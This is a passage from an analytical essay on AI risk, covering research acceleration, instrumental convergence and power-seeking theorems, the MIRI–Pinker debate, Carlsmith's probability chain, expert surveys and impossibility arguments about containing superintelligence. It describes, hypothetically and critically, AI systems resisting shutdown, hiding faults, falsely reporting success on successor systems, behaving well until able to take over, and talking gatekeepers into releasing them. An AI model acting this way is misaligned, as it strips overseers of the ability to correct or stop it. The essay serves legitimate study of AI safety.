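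Another possible explanation for the acceleration is a new training method. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models on three of four measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. AI agents were then too weak to have done much of the research behind these gains. The commenter nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, so Anthropic may just have benefited from reasoning training later. If so, the acceleration was a one-time increase in the pace of progress, and it is little evidence on whether AI speeds up its own development.

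OpenAI's record of pretraining loss raises a similar problem. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. The model gives a probability p to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln p over many tokens, so lower is better (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, gave the losses of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The probability typically given to the right token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

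Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the loss data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, 2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027.

The timing fits the idea that AI has started to speed up research, but gw offers a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and when it fixed the problem, two years of human research and a large stock of unused computing power took effect together. A few months of data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The acceleration should continue if AI is speeding up research, and fade if OpenAI is only working through a backlog.

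Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model could do far more. Broader indices of capability do not show the sharp break of 2026. As a possible explanation for this gap, METR hypothesised in a note of 5 December that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers, according to Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

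Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms, not more computing power, have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outside estimates have typically been too high. This evidence bears more directly on the model with fixed chips, because it makes large gains from software alone plausible. But Kaplan's figures count the computation in the training runs, not in all the experiments that led to the algorithms, and he still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The figures also don't show how much research each improvement took, which is what r measures.

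### Time to notice a mistake

The speed of the loop matters for control because people need time to notice that a system is going wrong, find out why and correct it. If this took three months, time horizons would grow about 1.8-fold in the meantime at the rate METR measured in November 2026, so people would still be dealing with much the same kind of system when they found a fix. If progress were ten times faster, horizons would grow more than 300-fold, and the company would have long since replaced the system the fix was meant for.

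A fault in an AI system that does AI research could spread to later systems. The system writes the code that trains its successor, and may also test that successor. If it tends to report success when it has failed, it could pass a flawed successor as sound, and that successor would do the next round of research. People could catch this by checking the work themselves. But as research speeds up, they can check only a shrinking share of it unless they use other AI systems, which may have the same fault.

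Faster research might also help people keep control. OpenAI hopes an automated researcher could work on alignment and build defences against dangerous AI. That would be enough only if safety research sped up as much as the research that makes AI more capable, and there is some reason to doubt it would. AI has improved most at tasks where a computer can check the answer, but no simple check can show that a system will still accept correction when it is much more capable.

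People would not lose control just because AI research moved fast, since a company that can pause its research can inspect its systems for as long as it likes. Eth and Davidson recommend watching for early signs of an explosion and putting safeguards in place before AI research is automated. Kaplan writes that, given the uncertainty about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". A pause would give people more time to look for a fault, but it would not help much if the system could hide the fault or stop them from correcting it.

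## Why a more capable system might escape human control

A system could hide a fault or resist correction even if nobody had designed it to. The standard argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. Highly capable AI systems will pursue goals. They will keep steering towards some outcome and find ways round whatever stands in the way.
2. Today's training methods do not reliably produce the goals that developers intend.
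3. For almost any goal, it helps a system to have more resources, to keep running and to keep the same goal.
4. A sufficiently capable system could get its way even if people tried to stop it.

If all four are true, building a sufficiently capable system by today's methods would probably lead to a loss of control. This could happen even if the system were not conscious and did not hate anyone.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and the book *Superintelligence* (2014). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has studied the subject for two decades, published a fuller statement in its 2025 essay *The Problem*.

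### Persistence and lasting goals

MIRI uses Stockfish, the top chess program, to illustrate how a system pursues a goal. If an opponent blocks one plan, Stockfish switches to another, and nothing the opponent does will make it play less than its best. MIRI thinks any system must work in roughly this way to finish long projects in an unpredictable world. People who say that chatbots don't seem to pursue goals often also say that chatbots are bad at long tasks, and MIRI thinks the two are connected.

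AI agents have since become much better at long tasks, which require persistence. But an agent can be persistent without having a goal that outlasts the task. It might spend hours trying to fix a faulty program, then stop once the program works. The chess program Stockfish never tries to prevent anyone from unplugging the computer, because it represents nothing beyond the chessboard. A system would threaten human control only if it pursued some goal in the wider world and could work out that people might interfere. Today's agents can partly work this out, because their training text describes how companies test and monitor AI, but it is much less clear whether they have lasting goals.

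### Goals that nobody intended

Developers build a modern AI system by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well. They do not write its goals directly, and several different goals could produce the same good behaviour. MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, which means choosing a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue, from inner alignment, which means getting the system to pursue the chosen goal at all. MIRI considers inner alignment more fundamental, because developers cannot yet reliably instil even a badly chosen goal.

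Its main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever led people to leave more descendants, but people ended up with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste guided them to good food until they invented sweets. The comparison is imperfect, since natural selection had no foresight, while developers can choose the training examples, test the result and try again. MIRI concedes that training is "much less random than natural selection", but argues that it also produces simple solutions that are just good enough.

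An unintended goal isn't always dangerous. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that AI systems with quite alien motivations could still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. By the same reasoning, a bank could safely employ a clerk whose only reason for not stealing is that he thinks thieves get struck by lightning, as long as he believes it whenever the safe is open.

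MIRI would answer that nobody can check the case that matters most, which is how a system would act if it had a real chance of taking over. Tests in which it has no such chance reveal little about this. Similarly, you learn nothing about whether a candidate would abuse great power by giving him power in a board game while he knows you are watching. This argument goes too far, since people do learn something about a colleague's character from small temptations. One of the main disputes is how much such lessons carry over to a system far more capable than the one tested.

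### Why different goals call for the same means

Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, even a robot that only plays chess would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because doing these things would help it play more chess. Bostrom used the term instrumental convergence for this pattern, in which very different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals, such as surviving, acquiring resources and keeping the final goal from being changed. Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee. It doesn't need a survival instinct to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off.

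Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues turned part of this intuition into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and a reward function gives each state a number. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If the four rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, each state is equally likely to have the highest, so staying on is the better choice with probability 3/4. With n states open to a running agent, the probability is

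n/(n + 1)

which approaches 1 as n grows. Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as, roughly, the best reward an agent could get from there, averaged over possible reward functions. In the example, power is 0.5 after shutdown and 0.75 if the agent stays on.

The theorem holds without assuming random rewards. Suppose one action leaves open a copy of every option that another action does, plus others. For any reward function, the action that keeps more options open does at least as well as the other in at least half of the possible ways to rearrange the function's values among the states.

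The proof assumes a finite number of states and an agent that always knows which state it is in and chooses perfectly. It also counts every rearrangement equally, whereas developers select for particular behaviour. They could reward a system for shutting down when told to, and in the example a large enough reward would make the agent choose shutdown every time. Turner later argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that training with rewards need not produce a system that aims at reward. The theorem therefore supports the claim that keeping options open is useful for most goals, but it provides little evidence about which goals training will produce.

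The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that the danger follows even if goals are random. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he works out what a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving its desires, and towards choices that leave it more options later. He finds no separate bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that his results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best. If a bias raises the chance that an agent will seize a power station from one in a million to two in a million, seizing it is still not the default outcome.

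Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, goes further, arguing that writers have defined the idea so vaguely that it may never have yielded a real prediction. That is a fair criticism of sweeping claims about "most possible goals", but a narrower claim still holds. A system that is switched off in the middle of a long task will usually fail to complete it, so the task itself gives the system a reason to avoid shutdown, unless something in its training outweighs that reason.

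### Gorillas and generals

Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans or a more capable system would prevail. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide. Many of the people who cleared their forests only wanted the land.

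The comparison with gorillas shows that a more intelligent species can gain power over another without malice. However, gorillas did not build humans, test them or decide when to release them, as people do with AI systems. To dominate the planet, humans also needed language, large societies and thousands of years of accumulated tools, as well as individual intelligence. An AI system, though, would start with much of the knowledge this produced from its training text.

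MIRI suggests picturing superintelligence as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as people, which would give them about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to need fewer tests and to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which they could test quickly. If such a system had the wrong goals, it might use the resources people need to live, remove people because they could build a rival AI, or make the Earth too hot for life as a side effect of running its factories. The figure of ten thousand is doubtful because MIRI bases it on how fast transistors switch, and a single step of thought may take a computer trillions of switches.

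Many people who reject MIRI's conclusion still accept that superintelligence could overpower its opponents. Amadori and colleagues note that the experts who expect the first builder of superintelligence to dominate every rival also expect its operators to keep it under control. Someone who believes a system could defeat the world's armies on its owner's orders can hardly be confident that the owner could defeat it in a fight. These experts must therefore disagree with MIRI about whether the system would ever fight its owner.

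### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he thinks such debates are a spectator sport. He stood by his view that most of the extinction scenarios are "preposterous". The two have since argued in long open letters.

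Pinker has denied for years that intelligence brings a desire for power. In a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he mocked the idea of a tool developing an "alpha-male lust for domination". Bostrom would agree, since he has argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. In the forum discussion *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a commenter replied that Pinker had overlooked instrumental goals. The chess program Stockfish captures pieces without any lust for domination, because captures help it win. Pinker could reply that engineers need not build a system with open-ended goals. According to Robbins's satirical review *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), Alexander believes that a machine can have goals its builders did not intend, which shifts the dispute from domination to training.

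Pinker also objects to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that could rise to omniscience. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a good reason to think it will level off just below the human level. He adds that abilities tend to rise together, since the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts. Pinker expressed doubts in 2019, 2022 and 2023 about further progress, but AI kept improving.

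The mathematical results of 2026 confirm Alexander's claim that AI can become more intelligent than people in areas where human superiority once seemed safe. But Pinker's point about experiment still matters, because mathematics doesn't require experiments. A system that is better at mathematics than any person might still have to guess how a particular army or virus would behave, and a failed attempt could alert people to what it was doing.

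#### Whether engineers can correct faults as they go

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker described AI as a technology like any other, which engineers develop in steps, test before use and keep adjusting for safety. Airliners became extremely safe in much the same way. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun takes a similar view. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including LeCun. In its reconstruction, he expects each person's AI assistant to block manipulation by other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

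MIRI argues that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", the first time a system has a real opportunity to take over. Engineers can study a plane crash and correct the design, but after an AI takeover, people might be dead or unable to correct the system. Earlier good behavior would be weak evidence that the system was safe, because a system with bad goals could best achieve them by behaving well until it had a chance to take over.

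Pinker's side reasonably answers that if capabilities rise gradually, some systems will attempt something harmful but be too weak or clumsy to succeed, and people can learn from those failures. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents, described in a later section, revealed faults while they were still survivable. But a rapid intelligence explosion could leave engineers too little time to apply such lessons. A repair might also fail to remove the fault and instead teach the next system to avoid detection.

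#### Whether one failure could be final

In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) attacks the grimmer ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote. In that ending, a superintelligence spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker's best objection, as Robbins reports it, is that AI relies on chips and electricity that people make, which gives humanity some protection.

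That seems right for now. A system that killed the workers who run its power stations would soon lose its electricity. But this dependence protects people only until robots can do that work, and a system capable of long-term planning could wait until then, as the one in *AI 2027* does. Robbins reports that Alexander expects people to hand power to the machines, which would make conflict unnecessary (a later section covers this). LeCun's rival defenders could also protect people, but only if their own goals are sound. If every assistant came from similar training, they might all share a fault.

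Koçak and colleagues found the same disagreement when they compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about how quickly capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The interviews contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. Disagreement came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. The guests of one podcast are not a representative sample, but if the disagreement is about causes and not values, evidence could in principle settle it, though decisive evidence about recovery might arrive too late to use.

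### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith used such premises to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe. His report concerns AI systems that have advanced skills, make plans and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He estimated the probability of each step in the argument, assuming that all the earlier ones had come true.

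| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
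| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

In one line, the calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Small changes of mind can have that effect: raising both of the 40% steps to 57% would double the result.

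Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker's complaint that people who fear AI build up a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Multiplying the probabilities of the assumptions addresses that complaint, since each doubtful one lowers the total. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky has the opposite worry, that anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a modest probability. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Ten steps at 80% each, for example, come to only 11%. People hesitate to write down 98% even when they should, and they forget how much their view of the later steps would change if the early ones proved true.

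A simple case shows how large the error can be. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of three steps towards disaster has a 70% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step has a 40% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 0.4³, or 6.4%. The correct answer is the average of 0.7³ and 0.1³, which is about 17%. Carlsmith's method avoids this mistake in principle, because each of his later probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened. In practice, it works only if he managed to imagine those earlier steps when he judged what would happen next, including, for example, a world where AI had already caused a trillion dollars of damage.

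Multiplying probabilities can also overstate a risk if the chain leaves out a point at which people would probably have stopped the disaster. Carlsmith's 5% covers only part of the danger from AI, since it excludes war, misuse and other routes.

### Asking the experts

The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, in what was then the largest study of its kind. Katja Grace and colleagues published the results in January 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10% or more.

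The wording made a great difference. When asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, researchers gave a median answer of 5%. When the question specified that this would result from people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. These answers are inconsistent, because the second question covers only some of the ways the outcome could happen. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Even more oddly, the researchers surveyed gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116.

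A newer AI Impacts survey covered 1,580 researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). More than half put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. Alexander thinks the numbers would be higher today. That may well be true, but the survey can't confirm it because the researchers answered in 2024, before the breakthroughs and break-ins of 2026. The survey is good evidence that concern is common outside AI companies, but weaker evidence about the size of the risk, because knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects on the world.

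Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of forecasting other events, have given lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% among AI experts. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. The institute also found that the typical answer from members of the public fell from a few per cent to less than one in a million when it asked for odds and gave examples of other rare events. Many people who answer "5%" may therefore mean only that something is unlikely.

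Individual estimates are even harder to compare because they concern different events, dates and conditions. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) discusses several of them. "P(doom)" is short for the probability of doom.

| Whose estimate | Event | Date or condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leadership | Human extinction | Unless governments soon take aggressive action | Over 90% |
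| Alexander, as Pinker reports | AI wipes out humanity | No date | 20% to 33% |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, quoted by Harford | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | Over 10% |
| AI forecasting systems, reported by Harford | AI kills about a billion people | By 2050 | Under 5% |

One person's estimate can also change a lot. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has at different times given a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within twenty years and put the existential threat at more than 50%. Harford reports that in 2026 Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. According to Robbins, Pinker calls such numbers "moods with decimal points". That is a fair description of a figure that someone gives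 without reasons. Carlsmith's estimate is more useful, because a critic can point to the step that looks wrong and see how much correcting it changes the total.

Harford doubts that trading such estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation, and prefers forecasts that people can check. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, is helping to produce checkable forecasts through the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, the project that produced the AI forecasts in the table. Its forecasts also cover smaller disasters, down to the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. A bad record on these would be a strong reason to disregard the same forecasters on extinction, though a good record would not prove them right, because extinction might come about in a quite different way.

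## What mathematical proofs say about controlling AI

Some researchers believe mathematics has already shown that people cannot control superintelligence. If they are right, forecasts hardly matter. They rely mainly on theorems about what computers cannot work out, the best known of which Alan Turing proved in 1936.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. A program that adds two numbers stops when it has the answer, while one that searches for an even prime greater than 2 never stops. For other programs, it is much harder to tell whether they will stop. A program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians worked on that conjecture for more than 250 years without settling it.

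The halting problem is to find one method that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program would finish. Turing proved that no such method exists. Suppose someone has written a perfect checker, H. They could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program P and runs H to check whether P would finish when given its own text. D runs for ever if H answers yes and stops if H answers no. When D is given its own text, it therefore runs for ever if H answers that it will finish, and stops if H answers that it won't, so H is wrong either way. A better checker might handle D correctly, but the same method would produce a new program that the better checker gets wrong.

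In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any property of input-output behaviour that some programs have and others don't, such as correctly telling whether any given number is prime. No method can decide correctly for all programs which ones have such a property. Fox (2024) points out in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that this limit concerns methods that must work for all programs. People can often establish what a particular program does. Rice's theorem also covers only what a program computes, not how it does so, and therefore doesn't rule out a method for counting a program's lines.

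### A harm-checker would solve the halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to AI. They imagined a perfect harm-checker, a procedure that takes any program, together with the state of the world as its input, and always answers correctly whether running it would harm people. They made the task as easy as possible by assuming that someone had already defined harm exactly. Then they took an arbitrary program T with an input I and built a new program around it:

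HaltHarm(T, I): run T on I, then harm people.

T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone by itself, and HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if T finishes. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T finishes. A perfect harm-checker could determine whether any program T finishes on any input I by checking HaltHarm. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so a perfect harm-checker cannot exist.

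The proof is correct, but it has nothing to do with intelligence. It would work equally well with "print a full stop" in place of "harm people", showing that no program can perfectly check whether other programs will print a full stop. Alfonseca and colleagues reach a conclusion about AI by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program on any input, so containing it means judging every program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge rejected this step in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people have reasons for what they choose to calculate, and engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

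Claims about the theorem have varied in strength. An early version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), called containment impossible in principle. The 2021 version calls only "total containment" impossible and accepts that approximate methods could make the error rate as small as anyone likes, though never zero. The Max Planck Society's press release, headlined *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, dropped that qualification.

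### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives a correct answer for every possible program. It does not show that any particular program is impossible to judge. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples illustrates the difference. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping, starting from a blank memory. No procedure can identify the busy beavers of every size. When they wrote, the record-holder among programs with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved that about 40 rivals would never stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining case and confirmed the record with a computer-checked proof. But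 the difficulty rises steeply with size. A six-state program known by 2021 runs for more than 10^36534 steps before stopping. An AI system is vastly larger than a six-state program, so being able to judge each program in principle may be of little practical help.

An imperfect checker can still be safe if all its mistakes are false alarms. Many compilers, which translate code into a form that computers can run, reject code that they can't show to be free of certain errors, including some that would have worked. A harm-checker could similarly approve only programs that come with a proof of safety. Finding such a proof may be extremely hard, but a short program can check it once it's found. Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, said in the press release that the result makes a containment algorithm "unusable". But a checker that sometimes runs for ever becomes usable if its owners set a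 deadline and reject whatever it hasn't approved by then, although they lose some safe and useful programs.

A time limit also removes the halting problem for any given input, because we can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for a million steps. Real computers have limited memory too, so every program on them must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. Halting is therefore decidable in principle for any real computer. In practice, the obstacle is the number of possible states, which exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe for a memory of only 300 bits. Testing for harm is even harder, because it requires knowing how the world would respond to the program's output.

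Engineers can also write programs that are easier to check. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that existing proof techniques work only for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, and that these programs could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. The real disagreement seems to be about whether a system can be both checkable and useful enough to be worth building, which the halting problem does not settle.

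Fox objects that containment depends partly on how a program works. Two programs might give identical answers while one of them briefly writes a secret into memory, where an observer could read it. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of this kind, so he considers it an open question whether containment is decidable. It may still be undecidable, since he also proves that some properties outside the theorem are. He suspects that it is, partly because Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI in five text conversations, persuaded three human gatekeepers to release him. Those conversations are evidence that people can be talked out of a precaution, but they have no bearing on whether a procedure can decide containment.

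### Yampolskiy's wider case

Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who doubts that anyone can guarantee permanent control of AI, uses Rice's theorem as part of a larger argument. The three main claims of his 2024 book are in its title, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*.

In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he explained that a neural network is a huge table of numbers. Researchers may discover that one part responds to faces without learning how the whole network reaches a decision.

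Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can consistently predict the exact actions of a system smarter than themselves, even if they know its goals. Anyone who could always predict its choices could make the same choices, and so would be just as smart. This is true of the chess program Stockfish, whose moves surprise even grandmasters. But everyone can predict that its moves will be legal, because simple code enforces the rules. People who want to control a system need to know that it will stay within certain limits, not what it will do inside them. Yampolskiy's best answer is that nobody would know which limits to set. The designer of a flight-booking program can list the errors to test for, such as a departure after the required arrival date, but no one could write such a list for a system that invents new physics.

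In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) uses a paradox to argue that AI cannot be controlled. If an AI is given the order "Disobey!", it disobeys whether or not it follows the order. This proves that no machine can follow every order, but the problem is the order itself. A system that replied "that makes no sense" could still be under human control.

A more serious problem is that the more an AI relies on its own judgement, the better it can protect people from their own foolish orders, but the less they control it. Yampolskiy gives the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" The car might brake at once in the middle of the motorway, pull over when it is safe, or guess that the passenger needs a toilet and drive to the next rest stop. A car with full authority might take the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order. Yampolskiy concludes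 that humanity can be "either protected or respected, but not both".

There is a real trade-off between safety and control, but his proof concerns having both completely, with 100% certainty. He accepts that some balance between them could give a very beneficial system with limited risk. He rejects that compromise for superintelligence because he thinks partial safety is worthless when all of humanity is at stake.

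Russell has answered arguments from Rice's theorem by pointing out that people can design a machine to be controllable and do not have to control an arbitrary one that arrives from outer space. Yampolskiy replies that there is about a 91% chance that the first human-level AI will be an arbitrary system. About 100 of the 10,000 people at a leading AI conference attend its safety workshop, and he estimates that even if they are ten times as productive as their colleagues, there is only about a 9% chance that one of them will build it first. This estimate deserves little weight because workshop attendance is a poor guide to how a company will design its products. A stronger reply is that Russell himself excluded methods that guarantee people won't understand the result, and today's neural networks, which developers train instead of writing, may resemble his machine from outer space.

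Yampolskiy also collects impossibility theorems from more than a dozen other fields. He reasons that a problem is unsolvable if solving it requires solving another problem that is unsolvable. This reasoning is valid, but he must also show that controlling AI requires solving the unsolvable problem. Arrow's theorem, for example, shows that no way of combining voters' rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Countries still hold elections because they can manage with an imperfect method.

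### How a small yearly risk adds up

Yampolskiy demands perfection mainly because control would have to last. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he compares controlling superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual-motion machine. He says it would be the most complex software ever written, and would have to work the first time and stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more. In another remark, quoted in *Designing for perpetual control*, he adds that the system would keep rewriting its own code, and each new version would have to be as safe as the last.

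A perpetual-motion machine would break the law of conservation of energy, however well someone built it. No known law of nature forbids a system from remaining safe. The comparison therefore depends on how small risks add up over time. If p₁ is the risk of catastrophe in the first year, p₂ the risk in the second, and so on, the chance of surviving n years is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The result depends greatly on how the risk changes, even when it starts at 1%.

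| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving a century |
|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% |
| 1% at first, then 2% higher each year than the year before (1%, 1.02%, 1.04%…) | 4% |
| 1% at first, then half as much each year (1%, 0.5%, 0.25%…) | 98% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year (1%, 0.5%, 0.33%…) | 95% |
| Either 2% every year or zero every year, with equal odds | 57% |

If the risk starts at 1% and halves each year, the yearly risks add up to no more than 2%, so the chance of surviving for ever is about 98%. In general, there is some chance of surviving for ever if the yearly risks add up to a finite total and none of them reaches 100%. If the risk is instead 1% divided by the number of the year, the total grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain. That can be a very weak warning, because in this case it would take about 10^30 years for the chance of survival to fall to one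 half.

The last row of the table shows the effect of not knowing whether a design is sound or flawed. If the answer is fixed, each safe year is some evidence that the design is sound, so the estimated risk for the next year falls. Yampolskiy also tends to treat any error as fatal, though most software faults do limited damage.

Still, halving the risk every year would be hard. After ten years, the risk would have to be about one in 100,000. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving while hackers and malicious users keep attacking them, which could make the risk rise. Superintelligence hasn't been built yet, so nobody has measured whether its risk is rising or falling.

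The same arithmetic applies to his own proposal. He told The Great Simplification that a pause would not be enough and that general superintelligence must be banned permanently, though narrow AI could still be used to cure diseases. If there were a 1% chance each year that somebody would break the ban, the ban would also have only a 37% chance of lasting a century. It might still be the safer choice, but only if its yearly risk were lower or fell faster.

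### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Before Yampolskiy made the perpetual-motion comparison, W. Ross Ashby made a similar one about his law of requisite variety. Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Yampolskiy quotes him as saying that the law, like the conservation of energy, at first seems only to forbid things but could prove just as useful.

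Suppose that a disturbance can take any of D forms and that a regulator can choose among R responses. Suppose also that, if the regulator gives the same response to two different disturbances, the outcomes will differ. Then

number of different outcomes ≥ D/R

With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, the regulator must use the same response for at least four disturbances, which leads to at least four different outcomes. It needs 12 responses to produce the same outcome every time.

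Ashby's law applies only when the same response to different actions by a system would lead to different outcomes, and that condition often fails. Cutting the power, for example, stops a machine whichever of a million things it was about to do. The law therefore doesn't support the common claim that a controller must be as complex as whatever it controls, which would mean that people can't control a superintelligence. Control would be difficult if the system could stop people from cutting the power, or if they needed it to keep working and had to correct each mistake separately.

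Yampolskiy also cites a theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby, often summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". He argues that people cannot model a superintelligence and therefore cannot regulate it. But the theorem concerns only the simplest of the best possible regulators, and a regulator counts as a "model" if its response depends only on the state of the system, so a good thermostat qualifies without understanding the house.

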